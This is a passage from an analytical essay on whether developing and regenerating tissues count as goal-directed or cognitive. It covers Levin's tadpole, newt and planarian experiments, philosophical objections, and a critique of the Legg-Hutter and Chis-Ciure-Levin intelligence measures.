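Pezzulo and Levin write, with suitable caution, that sorting algorithms of this kind "might comply" with James's definition because they work around defects and show abilities that nobody specified. Levin is also an author of the sorting study, which acknowledges that there is "no magic" in the results and that everything follows from the rules. Following rules doesn't by itself disqualify the programs, just as it didn't disqualify the homeostat. Selection sort has a reasonable claim to meet James's criterion, and bubble sort has a much weaker one. Much like the frog's spinal cord, selection sort moves on to a prepared alternative when its first attempt fails.

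A stricter definition, from Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, would exclude them all. It requires an action to begin in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances or switch strategies, and to end meaningfully, for instance by registering success or giving up. The marble just stops, and the sorting cells stop swapping when their rules no longer allow a swap, without any of them registering that the list is in order.

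Pezzulo and Levin suggest that a plain "for loop", which does the same thing to each item in a list, may lack the flexibility that James's definition implies. They add that only experiments can settle such cases, because a system may have abilities that are not written into its code. Experiments are a good idea, but with code this short, arithmetic can often settle the matter too. It is also not obvious that the loop would fail James's definition. If a programmer adds a line to skip unreadable items, the loop gets past defects by a prepared rule, much as selection sort does.

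## Flatworms and tadpoles that rebuild the right body

An embryo is much harder to predict than a sorting program. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) gives the example of a "frogolotl", an animal made of frog and axolotl cells. Axolotls are salamanders whose young have forelegs, which early tadpoles lack. Biologists have sequenced both genomes, but they can't predict whether a frogolotl would grow legs or which species' cells the legs would contain.

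Levin extends James's criterion to development, which James himself did not do. He thinks growing and healing tissue reaches the same anatomy by different means when something interferes. Much of the evidence comes from Tufts, where he and other biologists have deliberately disrupted growth and healing.

### Growth as movement through a space

Levin treats growth as a kind of movement through *morphospace*, the set of possible body shapes. Cells move the body from one anatomy to another by dividing, dying, migrating or changing shape. An axolotl that has lost part of a leg regrows the missing part wherever the cut was, and then the growth stops. Levin calls this "anatomical homeostasis" in *Bioelectric networks*. A process that only pushed growth forward would not explain why the axolotl grows a whole leg after one cut and just a foot after another.

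Fields and Levin (2022) claimed that all cognition involves competence in navigating some space. A rat moves through a maze, an embryo through morphospace, and a cell under stress through the possible patterns of gene activity. This claim is not very informative on its own, since an observer can describe any change as a path through some space, including a marble's roll to the bottom of a bowl. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, adds the stricter condition that an intelligent system avoids getting trapped in local minima. A local minimum is a place from which every small step leads away from the goal, although a longer detour would reach it. James's air bubbles are trapped in one when they lodge under the jar.

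Levin compares goals by their size, which he represents with the *cognitive light cone*. Pezzulo and Levin give a single cell a cone spanning a few microns and a few minutes. Cells in an axolotl's leg work together to build a whole limb, and a person can work to stabilize food prices in the next century. To explain how cones grow, Levin points to gap junctions, channels that let electric current and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. Cells connected this way could hold a target for the whole group that none of them holds alone.

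The cone has several dimensions, and a system can extend far in one but not in another. A honey bee, for instance, may navigate over long distances without looking far ahead in time. There is no obvious way to convert metres into days, so it is much easier to use the cone to rank a bacterium against a person than a bee against a salamander's leg.

Levin's *Darwin's agential materials* contrasts goal-directed development with *open-loop* development, in which cells follow local rules and the anatomy is whatever results. If development is open-loop, an experimenter who wants a different anatomy has to work out which rule to change, which is usually hopeless. If cells instead correct their anatomy towards a stored target, the experimenter could change the target and let the cells build the new anatomy. The two accounts therefore suggest different experiments, although local rules can also include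 plenty of feedback.

### Faces that recover and faces that don't

In 2012 Vandenberg and colleagues, including Levin, reported that tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* could correct badly formed faces. The researchers had caused the defects by disrupting a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes. Many of the misshapen or misplaced features became more normal as the tadpoles grew.

Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared defects that recover with defects that don't. They exposed some embryos to thioridazine, which affects dopamine signalling, and others to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, then moved them to clean solution. They measured the tadpoles' faces when feeding began (stage 45) and again around the time hindlimb buds appeared (stage 49). Each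 group had 24 to 30 animals, and untreated tadpoles of the same age served as controls.

| Feature | After thioridazine | After ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Eye shape | Abnormal, then normal | Normal, then abnormal |
| Angle of the mouth | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Angle of the ceratohyal cartilage | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Spread of the quadrate cartilages | Abnormal, then closer to normal | Abnormal, then worse |
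| Spread of Meckel's cartilages | Abnormal, then closer to normal | Abnormal, then worse in every animal |

"Normal" here means that the group no longer differed significantly from the controls, which doesn't show that the two were the same. Jones and colleagues also ran the experiment only once for each feature.

The ordinary explanation involves hormones and enzymes. In the recovering tadpoles, a gene for the hormone prolactin became slightly more active, as did genes for two enzymes that break down the material between cells. Only the rise in one enzyme gene, *mmp1*, passed the researchers' threshold. These molecules help to explain how a face can change shape, but not why it stops changing when it looks like a tadpole's. Local cues between neighbouring tissues might stop the change, though nobody has yet traced them.

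The goal description does specify where the changes should stop. It also led to the prediction that a face should recover from any disturbance, and early results supported this. Faces recovered after disruption of the ion pump, dopamine signalling and cartilage formation. According to Jones and colleagues, under the earlier model any defect short of a completely missing structure could start the repair. Experiments with ivermectin proved that wrong. The severity of the damage can't fully explain the difference, because the ceratohyal cartilage was about equally abnormal in both groups at stage 45.

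Jones and colleagues suspect that nerves explain the difference. Tadpoles treated with ivermectin had too few nerves in the face and tail, whereas those treated with thioridazine had too many. If nerves carry the signal that something is out of place, giving ivermectin would be like removing the thermometer from a thermostat, and control should fail, as Powers's test requires. But ivermectin may instead have damaged the tissue's ability to move, or affected a different group of cells. The researchers plan to alter the nerves of tadpoles that normally recover, which would help decide between these explanations.

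Jones and colleagues stopped measuring the tadpoles with scrambled faces before metamorphosis, so their data support a claim only about tadpoles, not the common summary that these tadpoles become largely normal frogs.

### A tube made from one cell

The wall of a newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells in cross-section. In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts whose cells carried extra copies of the genome. Cells with more DNA grow larger, but these newts were about the usual size and had fewer cells around each tubule. In the most extreme case Pezzulo and Levin describe, a single very large cell bends around on itself, leaving a channel down the middle.

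To produce this result, the cells must have stretched and bent as well as grown larger. Suppose a newt has five sets of chromosomes instead of two, and its cells have 2.5 times the usual volume. If the cells keep their proportions, each is 2.5^(1/3), or about 1.36, times as wide, so a ring of nine cells should become a ring of six or seven. For one cell to replace all nine without changing shape, it would need 9³, or 729, times the usual volume.

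Extra DNA changed the number of cells but not the size of the tubule, though the two normally go together. Powers recommended separating variables in this way to choose between possible goals. If the tissue controls either variable, it controls the size.

A biologist can explain this without a goal. The signals that stop growth may depend on crowding, tension or the concentration of some chemical, all of which can reflect a tissue's size rather than its number of cells. Cells also ordinarily bend, and in the smallest blood vessels a single cell sometimes forms the whole ring. With the goal description, a biologist could predict that size will hold before anyone knows the mechanism. But Fankhauser had his results decades before Levin proposed his framework, so here it only describes what biologists already knew. The newts also had large cells from the start, so they reached the usual anatomy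 by another route rather than recovering it after a disturbance.

### Eyes on the tail

In 2013, Blackiston and Levin tested whether a tadpole can use an eye in the wrong place. They grafted tissue that would develop into an eye onto the rear of *Xenopus* embryos and removed the natural eyes. None of the grafted eyes connected directly to the brain, but some sent a nerve to the spinal cord. The tadpoles then swam in a tank lit red and blue, where a computer tracked them and gave a mild shock to those in the red areas.

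Of the tadpoles whose grafted eye had connected to the spinal cord, about a fifth learned to avoid red light. Neither tadpoles without eyes nor tadpoles that received no shocks learned to avoid it. These controls are good evidence that the grafted eyes worked, though only in a minority of the tadpoles. Levin's later summary that "these animals can see out of an ectopic eye" omits that qualification.

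The spinal cord already carries sensations from the tail to the brain, and a brain that can learn that one signal predicts a shock can presumably learn the same about another. Ordinary nerve growth and learning may therefore be enough to explain the result. But someone who thought of vision as a fixed inherited circuit would have had less reason to try the experiment than someone who expected the animal to keep reaching its goals with rearranged parts.

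Whether the tadpole succeeds depends heavily on which goal the observer picks. It avoids shocks by a new means, but its body never moves the eye to the head, so it fails if the goal is a normal tadpole. It also has an intact brain, so its success at avoiding shocks provides very little evidence of what tissue can do without one.

### Heads that regrow in barium

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Barium chloride blocks the channels through which potassium crosses cell membranes, and it destroys the heads of the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. Worms left in the barium solution then grow new heads that tolerate it. Levin finds this remarkable because planarians have presumably never encountered the chemical in their evolutionary history.

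Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, placed 50 worms in separate dishes of barium solution and 35 in plain water. Most of the worms in barium lost their heads and regrew them, but some died. After 23 days the researchers measured gene activity in 12 worms with regrown heads and in six intact worms from the water. Some worms in the water had split in two on their own, so the researchers also measured six that had regrown from tail pieces, to control for the effects of regeneration itself.

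| Compared with intact worms | Genes more active | Genes less active | Share of all genes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads regrown in barium | 69 | 63 | 0.33% |
| Bodies regrown from tails in water | 647 | 1,206 | 4.7% |

The small number of changes in the first row matters to Levin's argument. A worm has tens of thousands of genes to turn up or down, and it somehow finds a small set that works, including several that affect the movement of ions. Kapsetaki and colleagues also asked whether different worms would find different solutions. They found one robust pattern and a possible variant of it, and worms in groups of thirty had much the same gene activity as worms kept alone.

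But the worms need not have recognized barium or searched through their genes. Blocking potassium channels upsets the voltage across a cell's membrane, as many other things can. A cell that already adjusts its channels and pumps whenever its voltage is wrong could respond to barium in the same way. The gene list also comes from worms that had already recovered. The activity of thousands of other genes might have changed in the first week and then returned to normal, which measurements on day 23 would not show. Because the researchers collected only fully regenerated worms, the results also omit any that responded differently and died.

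The goal description predicts that the worm will rebuild a working head, but not which genes it will use. An account based on voltage is more specific about genes, since it predicts changes in the activity of genes for ion channels and pumps. To distinguish a direct response from a search, researchers would need to measure gene activity repeatedly while the head degenerates and regrows.

### Two heads after a brief treatment

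Levin's best evidence for a stored target comes from experiments that change it. Normally, a piece cut from the middle of a planarian grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review, briefly blocking the gap junctions with a drug makes *D. japonica* grow a head at each end. These worms regrow two heads when cut again in plain water, long after the drug has left their tissues.

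In 2017 Durant, Morokuma and colleagues reported in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* that treated pieces grew into two-headed and normal-looking worms in a constant ratio. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again in water, the pieces produced both kinds in the same ratio. If the drug had failed to affect the normal-looking worms, they should have produced only one-headed worms. Their voltage pattern also differed from that of untreated worms, and when the researchers reversed this electrical change, later cuts produced one-headed worms again.

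Levin described bioelectricity as having "a powerful instructive role" in Tufts Now's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017). "Instructive" here means that the electrical state helps determine which anatomy the cells build. If it were merely *permissive*, the cells would need it to build anything, but it would not affect what they built. The reversal experiment is good evidence for the instructive role.

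Gene regulation and feedback can also explain the result. Many circuits have two stable states, like a light switch, and stay in the second after a brief push. But this explanation is easier to give once the result is known. The idea of a stored target predicted that a short electrical treatment, with no change to the genes, would alter what the worm built after later injuries, and it gave researchers a reason to cut open worms that looked healthy. The constant ratio fits the idea less well. A stored target of two heads should produce two heads every time, but only some of these worms grow two, as if the target were not fully set.

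The experiment doesn't test James's criterion directly, because the worm's goal has changed and not just its means of reaching it. It does support the idea of a goal, which later writers dropped from James's account.

The five questions apply more directly to the other four cases:

| | Displaced faces | Newt tubules | Tail eyes | Heads in barium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end, and who identified it | A normal tadpole face; the researchers | A tubule of the usual size; the researchers | Avoiding shocks; the researchers | A working head; the researchers |
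| What blocked the usual path | Drugs during early development | Oversized cells | Removal of the natural eyes | Blocked potassium channels |
| New means | Remodelling after the face had formed badly | Fewer cells, or one bent cell | A nerve from the tail to the spinal cord | A new head with altered gene activity |
| Had evolution, training or design prepared it? | Partly; metamorphosis uses some of the same molecules | Partly; cells bend in normal development | The ability to learn, yes; the tail eye, no | Responses to altered voltage, probably; barium, no |
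| Simpler account | Local cues start and stop the remodelling | Growth stops at a certain size, and cells stretch to fit | The brain learns from any signal that predicts a shock | Cells adjust their channels when their voltage is wrong |

### Can a worm's tissue be wrong?

The philosopher Fred Adams would not call any of this tissue cognitive. In *Cognition Wars* (2018), which is mostly about plants and bacteria, he accepted that they use information to control what they do, but so does a garage door that stops when its sensor detects a car. Adams thought cognition requires internal states that mean something about the outside world and can be true or false. When a person feels a room getting warmer, they are also registering faster molecules, but they can think that the room is warmer without thinking about molecules. A sensor's signal does not distinguish the warmth from the faster molecules.

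The flatworm's voltage pattern is the best candidate for such a state in these experiments, because it can differ from the body it is in. But this difference is not an error, just as a shopping list isn't false because the cupboard is empty. To satisfy Adams, the tissue would need a state that describes the body as it is now and is sometimes wrong. Even then, he would want to know whether that state had the kind of meaning that thoughts have.

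In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo defend the case for plants, which resemble regenerating worms in that much of their behaviour is growth. Their example of anticipation is a mallow, *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise and keep doing so for several days without tracking the sun. Adams doubted that this was the right kind of anticipation, since that would depend on the mechanism. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he confuses whether a plant anticipates with what enables it to, and that he assumes his conclusion if he allows only representations to count.

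They are right that the questions are separate. Even if an internal clock turns the leaves, the leaves still face east before dawn. But their reply doesn't show that anticipation counts as cognition whatever mechanism produces it. They also acknowledge that roots bending away from salty soil might be integrating many signals or might just be following a rule that salt overrides gravity. James's criterion groups both kinds of root together, but Adams would not. In 1890 James explained Romeo's success by Romeo's idea of Juliet, which put him closer to Adams than to Levin on this point.

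### The same function in different lineages

In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) raises a different problem, about comparing species. Biologists distinguish a *character*, a trait that persists through a line of descent, from the form it takes in a particular species. A person's upper canine and a narwhal's tusk are the same character, though they look nothing alike and do different jobs. Similar performance is therefore a poor guide to whether two species share a trait.

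Figdor applies this to *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, outputs and other states, regardless of what the system is made of. She argues that in evolution, the roles change along with the structures that perform them. An animal with a brain and a slime mould may both combine information before acting, but that doesn't show that they share the same ability to make decisions. The claim that all living things share basic cognitive abilities implies that those abilities survived every major change in bodily structure, including the origins of complex cells and of many-celled bodies. Figdor thinks this claim requires much more evidence than a matching definition, though she doesn't say it is false.

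A defender of James's criterion can answer that it compares performance and doesn't imply shared ancestry, just as gliders and gulls both fly without being related. Figdor (2024), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, allows for this answer. She distinguishes human, cybernetic and phylogenetic (ancestry-based) ways of thinking about cognition, and accepts that each can support valid research. James's criterion, as Levin uses it, belongs with the cybernetic kind.

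Levin doesn't always stay within it, however. In *Bioelectric networks* he argues that evolution took the electrical methods cells use to build bodies and reused them in brains. That is a claim about ancestry, so it needs the evidence Figdor demands. Cells throughout the body do have ion channels, and most connect to their neighbours, which is a good start. But Figdor points out that flies and mammals share the gene *Pax-6*, which is important for building eyes in both, although their eyes are not the same character. Body cells and brains may likewise share ion channels without sharing an ability to solve problems.

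### Does it matter if the word covers too much?

Many critics worry that the term "cognition" will stop being useful if it covers plants, tissues and bacteria. Colaço (2022), in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive*, notes that critics of plant cognition commonly say its supporters do not use the word literally. As his title indicates, he thinks the research can be worth doing anyway. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, similarly suggests that a cognitive view of plants may be more useful for guiding research into particular abilities than for deciding whether plants are cognitive.

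Levin accepts something close to this, but doesn't treat it as a concession. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he ranks systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. A clock needs rewiring, a thermostat needs a new setting, an animal responds to training, and a person may respond to an argument. Estimates of intelligence depend on the observer, and they can be too high or too low. Someone who credits a thermostat with hopes and dreams gains no extra control over it, and someone who treats a dog as clockwork will work much harder than necessary to change its behavior.

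In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, he adds that claims about cognition are about scientists' models, not the system itself. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon is right to see a patient as a machine, but a psychotherapist would be wrong to. He judges a framework by whether it leads to experiments and discoveries that would not otherwise have happened.

The two-headed worms are a success by that test, but false ideas can lead to discoveries too. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly treating heat as a fluid. If Levin were claiming only that his models are useful, Adams would have little to object to, since he called such talk "perfectly harmless" as a heuristic. But Levin also argues that scientists should drop the quotation marks when they say that a simple system "knows" something, because this differs from ordinary knowing only in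 degree.

He compares this with Newton's use of one word for what makes objects fall and what holds the moon in orbit. But Newton could also calculate that the moon, about sixty times as far from the earth's centre as an apple is, should accelerate towards the earth about 1/3,600 as fast, and it does. To compare a flatworm with a brain in the same way, Levin would need a quantity measurable in both. He and Chis-Ciure have proposed one, with the barium worms as an example.

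## Two formulas for scoring any system on one scale

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for very different minds before Chis-Ciure and Levin did. They wanted to compare people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots without favouring any kind of body or set of senses. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started with the informal definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments, and expressed each part of it mathematically.

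### Reward in every environment

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but environments differ in what they reward, so it has to use different means in each. This is close to James's fixed end and varying means, except that the designer of the environment decides what earns a reward, whereas James's frog needed air whatever anyone did to it.

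An agent's score is

score = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*) × *V*.

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in one environment. *ℓ* is the environment's *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count most.

The weights keep the infinite sum finite, but Legg and Hutter had a better reason for using them, which was to make the score reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations. People regard the simpler guess as the intelligent one. On an intelligence test, someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets credit, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

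By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue is not very intelligent, because it does well at chess and almost nothing else. It would score lower than a crude learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action a tenth of the time.

An agent can also raise its score by taking detours. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at a playground slide gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing and a larger reward for sliding down. A program that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom, rather as the bubbles stay under James's jar, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

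Nobody can work out a full score by hand, but three environments can show how much the score depends on the weights. Suppose the environments have description lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and that a specialist excels in the first while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1 bit) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
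| Second (2 bits) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third (3 bits) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score | | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Score with the weights reversed | | 0.175 | 0.525 |

The specialist scores slightly higher. But if the specialist's best environment takes 3 bits to describe and its worst takes 1, the generalist scores much higher, although neither has changed its behaviour.

### Who chooses the machine?

Description lengths can change like this because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A computer with the rules of chess built in needs only a few bits to set up a game, while another needs a program that spells out every rule. The formula therefore requires a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents,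 as long as the machines were simple.

For pure prediction, the choice of universal Turing machine hardly matters. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translating program, so switching machines changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, and changes the limit on an ideal predictor's mistakes by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents have no such guarantee.

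Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed and that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. AIXI's reference machine determines how likely the agent considers each environment before it has any experience. They constructed a machine that makes one environment very likely, in which everything is normal as long as the agent follows a set routine, but a single departure brings zero reward forever.

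With this machine, AIXI follows the routine unless it expects the routine to earn almost no reward. It never discovers its mistake, because it would have to depart from the routine to do so. If the task is to predict a series of binary digits and the routine gets every third one right, AIXI also gets a third right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The test can also give misleading scores because of how it weights environments, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and AIXI's usual first move there leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter proved that for any program, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum, and they called the score "entirely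 subjective".

Nobody would choose such machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter considered them unnatural. Excluding them, however, requires a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily others can imitate them, but no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines for which short programs can translate to and from some standard machine. Leike repeated in a thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this just moves the choice to the standard machine.

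Even short translations would not prevent much trouble. Adding about ten bits to the description of every other environment cuts its weight to a thousandth, as in the example with AIXI's first move. Reversing the order of the specialist and the generalist took only two bits.

The score has other drawbacks for comparing living things. No program can calculate description length in general, so Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left a practical test for later. They also said they didn't know how well a person would do, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. A flatworm would do much worse, since most of the environments involve nothing it can sense or seek.

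### How much faster than chance?

Chis-Ciure and Levin score a system on one problem at a time, which avoids the infinite list. They define the degree of intelligence as the saving in resources compared with blind search. Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their measure. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

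The paper credits James with the familiar one-sentence definition of intelligence, then describes a problem space with five parts: the usual states and moves, plus three more. Its first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP.

| Part | What it specifies | For the amoeba |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the system can be in, including the goal | Activity across about 500 patches of membrane |
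| Operators | The available moves, each with a cost | Pushing out a pseudopod (a temporary "foot") |
| Constraints | The moves that physics rules out | Tension that stalls a protrusion |
| Evaluation | How good a state is | Energy spent per unit of distance |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead the system looks | About one |

The horizon is the least convincing part. For the amoeba, it comes from the third of a second that the chemical takes to diffuse across the cell. For a regenerating flatworm, Chis-Ciure and Levin get about 22,000 steps by counting each second of the six hours that its stem cells spend in one phase of their division cycle. Neither duration shows how far ahead the organism looks, and this method would make any slow system seem to look far ahead.

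Search efficiency, *K*, is

*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent),

where each *τ* (tau) is the expected cost of reaching the goal, in energy, time or some other unit. *τ*_blind is the cost for a searcher that picks its moves at random, and *τ*_agent is the cost for the actual system. A *K* of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means that it is ten times more efficient.

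For the amoeba, the goal is 100 micrometres away, about ten times the cell's length. The cost of blind search is the time that a wandering cell would need, roughly *L*²/*D*, where *L* is the distance and *D* measures how quickly the cell spreads out when it has nothing to follow. Observers of single cells have put *D* at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The blind search therefore takes 10,000/40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds, at the lower end and about 20,000 seconds at the upper end. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the real cell 100 seconds, so

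*K* = log₁₀(15,000/100) to log₁₀(20,000/100), or 2.18 to 2.30.

The blind searcher is a good null model for this calculation. It is a real amoeba without a chemical to follow, so the comparison comes close to isolating what the cell gains by steering. The 100 seconds is more doubtful because it requires the cell to travel a micrometre every second. Chis-Ciure and Levin also write that the cell extends a pseudopod of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each pseudopod carried the cell forward by its full length, the trip would take 500 seconds and *K* would be about 1.5.

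The score also depends on the distance. The time a blind search takes grows with the square of the distance, while the time taken by a cell that heads straight for the goal grows in proportion to the distance. If the same amoeba crossed a millimetre at the same speed, its *K* would rise from about 2.2 to 3.2 without any change in its ability. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that *K* adjusts automatically for the difficulty of a task, but here it does not correct for the longer distance.

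### The iron filing's score

James's iron filings are a useful test of the formula. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a magnet pulls a filing 0.1 millimetres across through a centimetre of still water in one second. Without the magnet, the jostling of water molecules would move the filing at random, with a *D* of about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ square metres per second. Ignoring the filing's tendency to sink, it would drift a centimetre in about

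(0.01)² / (4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

which is more than 700 years. Its *K* is therefore about 10, eight points above the amoeba's, so the formula rates the filing about a hundred million times as efficient.

If someone puts a card over the magnet, the filing never reaches it and its cost becomes infinite. A randomly drifting filing would still get round the edge eventually, so the first filing's *K* falls from 10 to minus infinity.

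Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence in words as a capacity for effective search "despite unforeseen obstacles". But their formula only compares two costs, and the amoeba in their example has a clear path to its goal, so the example doesn't test whether the amoeba is intelligent by James's standard.

They could reply that the filing's null model is unfair, because they require the blind searcher to face the same constraints as the real system. If the magnet's pull counts as a constraint, it also acts on the blind filing, and *K* is 0. This reply is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which causes belong to the problem and which to the system's way of solving it. The amoeba's steering is also physics and chemistry. It seems natural to treat that steering as the cell's policy and the magnet as part of the surroundings, but the choice depends on where the observer draws the system's border,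 as Samengo argued about goals in general.

Including the obstacle in the test makes the comparison depend less on that decision. An experimenter can measure the time or energy needed to reach the goal, first on a clear path and then with a barrier across it. The filing fails completely the second time, while an animal that can find a detour only takes longer. Reid and colleagues' slime mould trap was a test of this kind. Their slime-coated dishes also provided an unusually good null model, the same organism without a usable trail.

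### Ten genes at once

The flatworms that regrew their heads in barium did face an obstacle, and Chis-Ciure and Levin give them a much higher score. Their calculation below is based on a 2019 experiment.

1. In the worms with new heads, 1.98% of 138,026 gene sequences had changed their activity, or about 2,700.
2. Suppose that recovery requires the right change in just ten of these. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
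3. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tries one new combination per division cycle of 30 hours, trying them all takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
4. The real worms needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
5. *K* is therefore log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶), or about 21.

The blind search would take about 190 billion billion years. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their null model extremely conservative and treat a score of 21 as a minimum. Some of their choices are cautious, such as limiting the search to genes that changed and letting 100,000 cells search in parallel. But they also assume that ten genes have to change and that only one combination of ten works, and these two assumptions raise the score enormously.

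The table shows *K* recalculated with one assumption changed at a time. The figure of 132 genes comes from Kapsetaki and colleagues' later experiment with barium.

| Assumption | Combinations per solution | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21 |
| Five genes have to change, not ten | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| A trillion of the combinations work | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| The search covers 132 genes | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
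| The search covers all 138,026 sequences | 6.9 × 10⁴⁴ | 38 |

The worm behaves the same way in every row, but its score changes by up to 30 points depending on which hypothetical blind searcher it is compared with. The filing and the amoeba differ by only eight points. It is hard to see how 21 could be a minimum when a later gene count from Levin's own group lowers it to 8.

### Keeping what helps

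A more serious problem is that the blind searcher learns nothing from getting nine of the ten genes right. In 1952, Ashby explained why this matters so much, using a system of *N* variables that each have a chance *p* of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them have to become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/*p*^*N* seconds. If they go one at a time and each stays stable while the next begins, the average wait is *N*/*p* seconds.

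With a thousand variables and a chance of one half, the first kind of search takes about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries and the second takes 33 minutes. (Ashby's printed figure of 8 minutes is an arithmetic error.) The parts have the same chance of success in both cases, but in the second they keep their successes.

His more everyday example uses the last digits of passing cars' number plates. Someone who insists on seeing ten cars in a row with the digits 0 to 9 in order will wait for about ten billion cars. Someone who can tick off a 0, then look for a 1, and so on, needs about ten cars for each digit, or a hundred altogether. Crystals grow in the second way, as single molecules join a crystal that has already started. They would never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at once.

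The flatworm may be in the second situation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten changes helps the worm a little by itself. In one round, 100,000 cells trying one gene each would cover all 2,700 genes about 37 times. If the worm adopts one helpful change per round, it finishes in ten rounds of 30 hours, or 12.5 days, while the actual worms took 37 days.

This search would have a *K* of about 22 under Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula, slightly more than the worm's. Yet the cells try things at random and keep whatever helps, without any knowledge of barium or genes.

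The figure of 12.5 days assumes that a useful change spreads through the worm immediately. If the 37 or so cells that found it had to outbreed all the others, each change would need about 11 more rounds, and the whole search would take about five months. That is too slow to explain the worm's recovery, but *K* would still be about 20.7. An efficient search and a fairly slow one can therefore both score about 21, as long as both can keep partial successes.

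Some evidence suggests that single changes can help. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that blocking calcium or chloride channels with drugs prevents barium from destroying the head, so the worm doesn't always need ten simultaneous changes to benefit. They also report that blocking TRPM channels removes the resistance that worms have acquired. At least one change may therefore be indispensable, though others could still help separately.

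Ashby's argument has a limit, which he described in *Adaptation in Iterated and Serial Systems* (1960), a chapter in the second edition of his book. If one part of a system keeps disturbing another, the second part may take almost for ever to adapt. If the parts are independent, the whole adapts in about the time that one part needs. Many tasks also have stages that build on one another, as when a puppy learns to run before it learns to catch rabbits.

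This could apply to the worm, because many of its ion channels affect the same membrane voltage. A change in one channel might help at first and then become harmful once another has changed. If that happens often, a worm that simply kept each helpful change would get stuck, so the real worm must be using a cleverer method. To find out, researchers could alter the relevant genes one at a time, then in pairs, and check whether the benefit of each pair equals the sum of the separate benefits.

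Even to follow the simple rule, a cell needs a signal that shows whether a change has helped, such as a voltage closer to normal, and a way to keep the change. Ashby's homeostat had the signal, but when its settings failed, it replaced them without keeping the parts that worked. A flatworm that kept partial successes would therefore do something the homeostat couldn't, though this is a much smaller achievement than a *K* of 21 suggests.

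### Open assumptions

Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate much of this criticism. They write that *K* is only as good as its null model, and that choosing a blind searcher is difficult. Their example is a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections. A random search could vary connection strengths, firing rates or the timing of every impulse, and each choice would shift *K* by some constant. In their view, the great merit of *K* is "forcing such commitments into the open", where critics can see how much each one contributes.

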